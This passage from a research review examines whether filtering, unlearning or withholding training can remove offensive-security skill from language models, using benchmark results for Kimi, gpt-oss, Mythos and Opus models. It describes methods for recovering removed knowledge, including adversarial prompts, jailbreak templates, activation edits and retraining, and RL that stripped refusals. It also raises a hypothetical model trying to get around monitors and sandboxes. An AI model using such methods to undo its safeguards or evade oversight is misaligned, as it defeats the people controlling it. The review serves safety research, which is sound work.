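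Two of the nine tests account for four fifths of the RedSage gain, which averaged 3.75 points for the base model. Its score rose from 63.5% to 78.4% on naming the type of weakness behind a described flaw, and from 75.1% to 87.2% on judging whether statements based on vulnerability records are true. The other seven tests improved by about one point on average. On the team's own multiple-choice questions about offensive skills, the score rose only from 88.2% to 88.7%.

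This is roughly what we would expect if the original model had already learned most of the general material but lacked details of the catalogues. If its 36 trillion training tokens contained the same share of security text as FineWeb, it had already seen about 190 billion tokens on the subject, some fifteen times what the team added. However, the offensive-skill questions left little room for improvement, since even OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 scored only 91.4%. They also test only whether a model can recognise the right technique in a list of four, not whether it can use it. Some of the gain on vulnerability records may be recall of the training text, because security benchmarks often draw on the same public records. Ovadia and colleagues removed the overlapping records they could identify, but warn that paraphrased versions may remain.

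In both projects, a small amount of well-chosen text helped more than a large amount of ordinary text. The RedSage model trained only on curated material gained 3.6 points, while the one trained only on web text gained 1.9. Ovadia and colleagues trained a comparison model on about 2.4 billion tokens of unrewritten security text, more than twice as much as MiST was trained on, and it did worse than MiST on nearly every test. The number of tokens a filter removes is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge it removes. A filter could cut most of the web's security pages and make little difference to what a model learns if it kept the catalogues and a few good textbooks.

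Only part of the MiST gain came from the rewritten security text, because the model also had new assistant training, including 1.2 billion tokens of general instructions. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% with the assistant training alone and 62.4% with mid-training on the security text as well. The security text therefore added 4.8 points, a little over a third of the improvement at that stage.

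PrimeVul, one of the MiST tests, comes closer to the reasoning an attacker needs. It contains pairs of real C or C++ functions, one vulnerable and the other a patched version. A model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly, so guessing at random on each function would score 25%. Mid-training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 2.9% to 14.0%. When the researchers trained the finished models on PrimeVul's own training examples, the best score was 21.3%, from the larger model when it reasoned step by step. All of these scores are below chance, probably because the models tended to give the same answer for both functions in a pair.

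Training on a billion tokens about vulnerabilities taught these models to talk about flaws much better than to find them. The models were fairly small and were tested with their separate reasoning modes switched off, so the result doesn't limit what a larger one could do. Still, it suggests that the ability to spot flaws comes largely from other training, perhaps from reading and repairing a great deal of code. Ovadia and colleagues did not comprehensively test tool use or long tasks, so their results provide little evidence about those parts of offensive security.

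The full training process for the 8-billion-parameter MiST model took only about seven hours on eight graphics processors. However, both teams started from models that already contained plenty of security knowledge and whose developers had not filtered it out. A filtered model might need more text to reach the same level, particularly if it had also lost the background knowledge needed to understand the catalogues.

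### A hypothetical filter

Even an accurate filter makes a large number of mistakes when the corpus is this big. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical example, that FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, that exactly 89.8 billion of them are about security, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly removing 1% of everything else. In billions of tokens:

$$\text{security text left in}=0.05\times 89.8\approx 4.5$$

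$$\text{other text removed}=0.01\times(15{,}000-89.8)\approx 149$$

Nearly two thirds of what the filter removed would have nothing to do with security. About 4.5 billion tokens of security text would remain in the training data, about seventy times the source material Ovadia and colleagues used to build their mid-training set. The pages the filter missed would be less useful than hand-picked ones, but they could easily include several copies of the important facts.

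Losing 149 billion tokens is less harmful than it sounds, because 99% of the other text remains. The harm depends on which text is lost. A security filter will rarely remove recipes, but it could easily remove bug reports, networking guides and discussions of memory management. If its errors were concentrated there, it could remove much of the text that a model learns programming from, even with a low average error rate.

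The 1% false-positive rate is an assumption, and it is too high for the RedSage classifier on this corpus, since that classifier flagged only 0.51% of the documents, correctly or not. At a rate of 0.1%, the filter would remove about 15 billion tokens of other text instead of 149 billion. Recall would still be a problem, because the RedSage classifier found 90.2% of the security documents in its validation set, below the 95% in the example.

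This arithmetic shows why diffuse content is hard to remove completely, but it can't be used to estimate how much dangerous content would remain, because it treats every security token as equally dangerous and every mistake as equally likely. A filter aimed at working exploits might have much less text to find and do better. It might also do worse, if the most useful explanations were in patches and bug reports that contain few of the words it looks for. The calculation also leaves out whatever a model learns about attacking software from text that isn't about security.

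### Moonshot's filtered model

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to keep a very large model's programming ability while removing cyber-related data from its training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company plans to release the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with open weights. On Moonshot's internal benchmark, which tests finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures.

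If these figures are right, the filter doubled the model's shortfall from a perfect score, from 9.5 to 19 points. But the filtered model kept most of its ability and still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot's other improvements to the new model seem to have added more hacking skill than the filtering removed.

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the material was removed from mid-training text and reinforcement-learning environments, rather than pretraining data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as a post-trained successor built on the same base as Kimi K3, so the base model had already learned whatever its pretraining text contained about security. The small drop may show only that removing material late is not enough. The News International also reports that the security content and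 vulnerability-research tasks had entered the later training data naturally, which is consistent with security being mixed in with ordinary programming.

The result is also hard to interpret because Moonshot removed both text and practice tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the scores. The newspaper compares the two versions only on hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, but measuring the filter's effect on programming would require scores for both versions, not a comparison with an older model. The weights were unpublished at the announcement, so outsiders could not yet test how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points.

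Weaker evidence suggests that exploit skill can lag behind general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects Kimi K3's poor results on exploits with a US official's allegation that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If the Anthropic model had declined to write exploits, Kimi K3 would have learned little about them from its outputs. This is speculation based on an allegation, and the measurement is also uncertain. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks, while the other models had a wider range of tests. A model could do badly on those tasks and still be good at using tools or carrying out a long operation.

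In a cleaner experiment, researchers would pretrain two models, one with offensive security text and one without, and compare them on ordinary programming and each of the four parts. They would also retrain the filtered model to see how long the difference lasted. The pretraining results from *Deep Ignorance* and the medical experiments can't replace this experiment, because biology and medicine share much less useful text with programming than offensive security does.

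Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, thinks removing offensive security knowledge is worth trying. He says it might be difficult to do without damaging ordinary software engineering, but that he had expected biology to be difficult too. His main reason is AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Many proposed safeguards, such as monitors and restricted environments, are software, so a model that knew less about breaking software would have more trouble getting around them.

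The comparison with biology is only mildly encouraging, because security overlaps much more with everyday technical work. The argument from control is stronger, partly because it requires less of the filter. A developer who keeps the weights private doesn't have to worry about strangers retraining the model, so the filter would be useful even if its effects were easy to reverse. It would still have to reduce what the model can work out from ordinary code, and the developer would have to stop the model from looking up the rest. O'Brien has become more cautious about open-weight models and now stresses that filtering alone is insufficient.

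## What happens when security knowledge is unlearned and taught again?

If a model has already learned about offensive security, its developer can try to make it unlearn that knowledge, which takes far less compute than pretraining a new model on filtered text. Researchers often judge the result by the model's score on WMDP-Cyber, the security part of the WMDP benchmark, and often use RMU as the baseline method. Several methods lower the score almost to chance. It is less clear whether the model has lost the knowledge, or how well the score reflects the ability to break into a computer.

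### What WMDP-Cyber tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) organises its security questions around four stages of an attack. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), finds a vulnerability and writes an exploit for it (weaponisation), delivers the exploit, and then tries to keep control of the machine unnoticed. Li and colleagues concentrated on weaponisation because it is often the hardest stage. Writing an exploit for a valuable target can take years, but once it is packaged in a ready-made tool, far less skilled people can use it.

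Every question has four options. The weaponisation questions ask what source code and assembly (a processor's low-level instructions) mean, what network packets and files contain, and what well-known security tools do. A few involve writing a very simple exploit. The questions about later stages of an attack mostly concern popular attack software. The benchmark is a fairly direct test of facts and familiarity with tools. It tests reasoning from a flaw to an exploit only in small pieces, and it can't show whether a model could carry out a long operation. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary steps.

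The questions are also deliberately one step removed from the most dangerous material. To check whether they were a fair substitute for it, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The private set contained only biology, so it doesn't show whether the public security questions are a fair substitute.

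### How RMU works

RMU needs two collections of text: a forget set on the unwanted subject and a retain set representing everything the model should still know. For the security forget set, Li and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub for documents on the benchmark's topics and kept the most relevant passages. They used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also collected harmless computing text, but unlearning worked better without it because text so close to the forget set let the model relearn what it was supposed to lose.

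The next step is to pick one of the model's layers. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, that represents the token and its context. Before training starts, the researchers draw a single random direction $u$ for the activations at the chosen layer. In the recipe given in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), each element of $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the whole vector has length 1. A constant $c$ sets how far to push. The researchers then fine-tune the model to reduce a loss with two terms, which *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives as

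$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation of the model in training at token $t$, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the activation of an untouched copy, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. The first term is smallest when every token of security text produces the same vector, $c\,u$, whatever the text is about. The second term penalises any change on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty. Training adjusts only a few of the lower layers. The layers above them are unchanged, but on security text they now receive a vector that carries no information about the text.

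Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU lowers the model's confidence in each token it produces. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, RMU is also very sensitive to keywords. Once a dangerous concept appears in a prompt, the model's activations abruptly become distorted and stay that way for every later token.

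Li and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which uses the same two terms but chooses the direction less arbitrarily. They told the model that it was a novice at a skill such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), then that it was an expert, and pushed its activations along the difference between the two. They tested CUT and three earlier unlearning methods on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model, and CUT alone on the larger Yi. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge. All scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25.

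| Model and treatment | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, untreated | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Zephyr 7B, SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B, untreated | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi 34B, CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

CUT was clearly the best of the four, since the others either left most of the security score in place or badly damaged general knowledge. But the security results are harder to interpret than the biology results. Zephyr started 40.5 points above chance in biology and only 17.9 above it in security, so a security experiment has less than half the range for measuring forgetting or relearning. SCRUB also had less effect in security, where it removed only a quarter of the above-chance score, compared with half in biology.

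CUT also did some damage that the overall MMLU score doesn't show. It left college computer science largely intact but greatly reduced the score on computer security, a subject that defenders need as much as attackers do. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning may harm both groups, and suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved security professionals.

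That arrangement works only if the company keeps the weights to itself, and the researchers assumed that it does when they attacked CUT. One attack searched automatically for a string of characters that would make the model answer. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi model, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor. They tried this on only one security question and one biology question. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations. The classifiers did little better than chance, and the researchers took this as a sign that CUT had not just hidden the knowledge superficially.

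However, a later analysis of RMU, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (LessWrong, 2024), concludes that the method works mainly by flooding the model's internal state with junk whenever the subject is dangerous. Removing one direction from the activations mostly restored coherent answers and recovered a large part of the dangerous knowledge, without further training. Some of the knowledge was not recovered, so RMU seems to have a deeper effect as well. Still, a classifier's failure to find an answer in activations full of junk is poor evidence that the model has lost the answer.

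### Redirecting activations without changing the weights

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, change the model's activations as it runs and leave its weights unchanged. They group the texts to be forgotten by topic and store the model's average activation for each group. When a user sends a question, a small separate model compares it with the groups. If the question is similar enough to one group, the system rotates the main model's activations away from the stored direction without changing their length. Otherwise the main model answers as usual.

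This lowered Zephyr's score on WMDP-Cyber from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Turani and colleagues report 28.20% and 57.50% for RMU, so the new method is slightly better on both measures. At most about 2,400 of WMDP's 3,668 questions can be about security, so each security score has a sampling error of roughly one point.

No relearning is needed to recover the knowledge from an open-weight model because, as Turani and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with the weights has the original model. They intend the method for companies that keep their weights private. Even then, it protects only against questions it recognises. On a different benchmark, about fictional authors, 86% of the questions that should have triggered the intervention did so, falling to 74% when the team wrapped them in standard jailbreak templates. The rest went to the unaltered model.

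Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, claim a similar gain for a method that does change the weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to find the features most and least related to security, then pushed the activations for security text towards the unrelated ones. On a 2-billion-parameter model, they report accuracy on WMDP-Cyber 3.22% lower than with RMU. But 25% is probably not the right target, so improvements of two or three points towards it may not be worth having.

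### Why the target is nearer 30% than 25%

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) read a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One is about the command that changes a file's permissions, and another is about compressing files. Anyone who uses a Linux computer might know the answers, and a model that has forgotten only how to attack computers should still get them right.

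Their calculation is for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that scored 58% before unlearning. Suppose that after perfect unlearning it guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and does as well as before on the 20 harmless ones. Its score would be

$$\frac{108\times 0.25+20\times 0.58}{128}\approx 0.30$$

The harmless questions are more basic than the rest, so the model probably gets more than 58% of them right. If it gets all of them right, the score becomes

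$$\frac{108\times 0.25+20\times 1}{128}\approx 0.37$$

The ideal result for this model is therefore between 30% and 37%. Easley and Farquhar's own method reached 37%, the top of that range. The method trains the model's middle layers until a classifier can no longer tell from the activations that a question is about offensive security. They report that it hardly affected the model's performance on general computing, whereas RMU often made the model write strings of nonsense.

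The estimate rests on one team's judgement of a small sample. If sampling error is the only source of error, the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, which would put the floor for Gemma between about 28% and 33%. The floor also depends on the model. For Zephyr, which starts at 43.10%, the same calculation gives a range from about 28% to 37%. RMU's 28.20% is at the bottom of that range, and activation redirection's 26.47% and CUT's 24.9% are below it, although sampling error could explain the small gap for activation redirection. A model that scores 25% may also have forgotten harmless knowledge, such as how to compress a file, even though the score looks perfect. That would fit the fall in scores on MMLU's computer security questions.

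The harmless questions could also account for much of what the original model seemed to know. If Zephyr answered all of them correctly, its accuracy on the dangerous ones would have been only

$$\frac{0.4310-20/128}{108/128}\approx 0.33$$

That is 8 points above chance, compared with 18 on the full benchmark. This is an extreme case, since a 7-billion-parameter model probably gets some of the easy questions wrong. But to measure how much attack knowledge a model lost or later recovered, researchers should score the two groups of questions separately.

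### Retraining an unlearned model

Someone who has the weights can train the model on security text, so he doesn't need a clever prompt. Such text is easy to find. Li and colleagues collected their own forget set from public pages on GitHub. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that the difficulty of assembling dangerous biology text would deter attackers, but there is much less reason to hope for that with security text.

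The token counts for RMU come from medicine, where a little retraining reversed the unlearning, so any figure for security based on them would be an inference. The mechanism is the same in both subjects, because nothing in RMU's loss depends on the subject of the forget set. Deeb and Roger's experiments are closer to the WMDP benchmark, since one of their sets of facts came from it, and retraining brought back most of the hidden information in that set too.

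*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR, a method meant to make unlearning survive retraining. The researchers first applied unlearning for biology, chemistry and security to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then trained the model so that the knowledge would not return after simulated attacks, each consisting of 64 steps of fine-tuning on one of several kinds of text. They report that TAR withstood significantly more attacks than any earlier safeguard, including attacks using data held out of its training. They describe this as the first demonstration that strong tamper resistance may be possible.

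The result is encouraging because it covers security as well as biology, and because the team fine-tuned the model instead of just prompting it. But a defence trained against 64-step attacks also has to work against much longer ones, since O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered biology models ran for about 10,000 steps. It also has to work against training recipes that its designers never tried. The team claims that TAR improves resistance against "nearly all" of their simulated attackers, but a real attacker can try several recipes and keep the one that works.

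Two years later, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) were still pessimistic in their survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They distinguish between a model that no longer expresses some knowledge, one that represents it more weakly internally, and one equivalent to a model that never trained on it. They argue that only the last gives meaningful protection when the knowledge is hazardous, a category in which they include cyberattack techniques. None of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it. They also find that benchmarks such as WMDP are good at showing that a model has stopped expressing something, but can't certify removal when an attacker retrains the model. Easley and Farquhar likewise concede that their own method doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and that the knowledge may be inexpressible rather than absent.

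Relearning scores in security should also be compared with the corrected floor. If retraining raised Zephyr's WMDP-Cyber score from 26% to 30%, the whole gain could come from questions on topics such as file permissions. A return to 43% would be harder to explain that way.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and security. Nobody had unlearned security knowledge from the model beforehand, and the filter on its pretraining text was aimed especially at dangerous biology. The experiment therefore measures how much hacking ability further training could add, rather than how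 hard it is to restore removed knowledge.

A short additional stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0% and left general ability intact. The researchers then taught the model security through reinforcement learning in a programming environment, where it tried to solve capture-the-flag challenges. It trained on the high-school, college and uncategorised challenges. The researchers used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. Keeping these sets separate matters because a model could otherwise score well by remembering solutions. They also tested the model on five simulated networks, where it had to explore and chain several steps together.

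Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, but the resulting model still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either subject.

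The team expected more training to bring targeted improvements rather than a general leap, because OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and scaffolding, which is software that organises the model's attempts. Neither had much effect on security performance. This suggests that the model's main weakness was in carrying out tasks, since worked examples could have supplied missing facts. But the trials were brief, and better examples might have helped more.

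The biology results show a similar gap between knowing and doing. Further training, with access to a web browser, substantially improved many of the scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. It became very good at answering written questions but still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that task. OpenAI had also halved several biology datasets in pretraining, with little apparent effect on the model's scores, so reducing the data on a subject is evidently much less effective than removing it.

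The study estimates roughly the most that one company's methods could get out of one model in 2025. An attacker who starts with a stronger open-weight model would be closer to any given capability threshold, and one with better practice tasks might gain more from the same training. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for the security tests, but they expected that a professional could solve all five simulated networks and most of the challenges. If so, a model that does badly on these tests lacks skills it would need to run an attack alone.

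### Why facts and tasks can have different relearning costs

A WMDP-Cyber score is an average over separate questions, so every fact a model regains raises it a little. Success on a long task depends on many steps together. Suppose, as a simplification, that an operation has ten steps, that all of them must succeed, and that the model completes each one independently with probability $p$. The chance of finishing is then $p^{10}$.

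| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model whose success rate at each step of a long operation rises from 50% to 70% has regained a good deal of skill, but its rate of completing whole operations would barely change. A later rise from 90% to 95% per step would increase the completion rate much more. Real agents can retry failed steps, which makes the completion rate climb less steeply, but the amount of relearning needed still depends heavily on whether the model has to match the reference model's success rate per step or its completion rate.

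Relearning facts and relearning skills also require different materials. A model can relearn facts from ordinary text, so tokens are a sensible measure of how much training is needed. Relearning skill at tasks may require practice in an environment that can check whether an attempt worked, as in OpenAI's experiment, where most of the resources go into computing and building the challenges. The number of tokens of security text would be a poor measure of how difficult that is. This fits Ovadia and colleagues' finding that more security text improved knowledge of flaws much more than the ability to spot them.

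Performance on tasks can also be easier to recover than facts. An agent with a search tool can look up a command it has forgotten, and it may never have lost the programming skill behind much of the work. If one security term is enough to scramble everything after it, an RMU model would probably fail at almost any long security task, including the parts that need no security knowledge. Its task score would then exaggerate how much it had forgotten, and could recover quickly once retraining cleared the interference. A filtered model might instead have lasting gaps in its factual knowledge but lose little on tasks where it can read the documentation.

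## What changes when a frontier model is given no training on cyber tasks?

A developer worried about hacking skill can also choose not to teach it. The model would still learn whatever its pretraining text contains about security, but it would get no practice at attacking computers afterwards. No published experiment seems to compare two copies of one model that differ only in whether they had this practice. The nearest substitute is a series of models that Anthropic released in 2026. The company says it did not train some of them for cyber tasks, and it gave many of them the same tests. The models also differ in other ways, most of them undisclosed, so comparing them can only suggest causes.

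Anthropic sells its Opus models to anyone. Its Mythos models, which are stronger at security work, go only to organisations it has vetted.

### Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was far better at attacking software than the company's earlier models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software. It describes the skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and adds that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

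One of Anthropic's tests uses programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that checks open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding programs large amounts of generated input and watching for crashes. The model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where test data goes into a program. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model causes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides what the program does next.

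The older Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It caused two to four times as many crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the older model's tier 1 count includes the more serious ones. The increase in full hijacks, from none to ten, was more striking.

Anthropic also gave both models a set of bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview 181 times. A model may use the same bug in many attempts, and most of the 181 exploits seem to be repeated successes with the two easiest bugs. Anthropic's later reports put the number of attempts at 250, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate 72% with all the bugs included. *Firefox 147*,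 a third-party summary of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), also gives the results without the two easiest bugs. In that case, Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in only 4.4% of attempts, though it made at least partial progress in 85.2%.

Some of the evidence rules out simple recall. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview look for flaws that nobody had reported, since it can't have read about those in training. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a memory flaw in a program for running virtual machines, but failed to produce a working exploit for it.

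*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that recall can't explain either. The model attacked a known browser flaw with a plan that one of the benchmark's designers had once discussed with another expert. The two had dismissed it as too complex, and there was no public information on using that technique for this flaw. No document contained the plan, so a filter could not have removed it, but a filter might have removed the general explanations of exploitation that the model presumably built on.

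The word "explicitly" also allows for some security training. Mythos Preview's pretraining data probably included plenty of security text, and its programming exercises may have included security problems that nobody chose for their security content, as Moonshot's reportedly did.

### Epoch AI's assessment

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these claims, and some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from developing exploits for known ones.

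Epoch AI largely agrees with Anthropic about exploits. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models as equal, partly because they used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests were too easy to separate them.

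Epoch AI is much less certain that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to the model so they could secure their software. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations then rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in usage credits, so the companies may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. An older model with the same budget might have found many of them too.

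Two further observations suggest that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is fairly weak evidence, because recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for one. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview examined their code. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that the earlier tools had found nearly everything the new model would have found, although this result is little guide to how the tools would compare on code with more flaws left in it.

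Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. This comes partly from its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A model that can't write exploits will therefore be less useful to someone who has to sort through many bug reports.

According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, regards attack skills as increasingly a by-product of general gains in areas such as autonomy and programming. This is close to Anthropic's view, but it covers GPT-5.5 as well as Mythos Preview, so it doesn't depend only on what Anthropic says about its own training.

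### The attempt to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7

If models gain hacking skill as they gain general ability, a developer who wants less of it has to do more than leave out cyber training. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.7, the next model it released. According to ITPro, the company said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, meaning it tried to lower security skill more than other skills. It is unclear from the statement whether Anthropic removed data, trained against certain behaviour or did something else.

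It is hard to tell whether the reduction worked. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, describes the model as more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar to it in security. The reduction may have cancelled the gain that general progress would otherwise have brought, or it may have done nothing and this particular upgrade happened not to help with security. A copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction would distinguish the two explanations, but only Anthropic could make one.

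The reduction left some exploit skill. Cheng and colleagues tested several Claude models on twelve smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The real exploits of these contracts became known only after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.7 broke into one contract that no other model except Mythos Preview did.

### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" it on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes whatever security skill it has to general improvements. Quartz (2026) describes this as a deliberate decision to withhold cyber-focused training, and reports that Anthropic did the same with the previous model, Opus 4.8.

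Press coverage focused on the OSS-Fuzz results, where Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but produced far fewer full exploits. The system card confirms those numbers and adds several other tests, all run with the usual safeguards off. The card's version of OSS-Fuzz has about 830 entry points, all with known crashing inputs, so its crash rates are much higher than those in the April test. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 capabilities it achieves on the way to a full exploit. CyScenarioBench, from the security firm Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks. The results for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

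| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets crashed | 38.5% (disputed) | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full hijacks | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox, at least partial control, of 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 | 245 or more |
| Firefox, full exploits, of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| ExploitBench, mean capabilities, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 12.61 |
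| ExploitBench, full exploits, of 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| CyScenarioBench, solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | not given |

The 38.5% crash rate for Opus 4.8 is doubtful because Epoch AI, which took its number from the Mythos 5 system card, gives 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share of targets on which the model failed. If 61.5% is right, Opus 5's crash rate is 18 points higher than its predecessor's, rather than 41.

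Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on every measure in the table. On full exploits, it closed 31% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in OSS-Fuzz, 55% in Firefox and 75% in ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 managed two full exploits and Opus 5 managed 99. If Quartz is right that neither model had cyber training, these gains are the clearest evidence that leaving out targeted training doesn't keep exploit skill out of a model.

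The remaining gap is real in Firefox and ExploitBench but less certain in OSS-Fuzz, the result the press reported most, because the counts there are small. If two equally good models produced 17 hijacks between them, chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, where the model has to get from one machine to the next until it reaches a goal, and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 took over the first network in eight of ten attempts. On the second, which has some basic defences, it got as far as step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. The third is an industrial control system that only Mythos Preview has completed, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Opus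 5 failed to complete it but got further on average than Mythos 5.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's own results. The institute builds its networks with weaknesses that are common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get far into such a network without a new browser exploit. If that explains the difference, withholding cyber training would protect well-maintained software more than it would protect a small company that hasn't installed its updates. CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well, since it also tests long operations and Opus 5 was well behind on it, but Anthropic used only nine of its challenges.

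### Are finding and exploiting separate skills?

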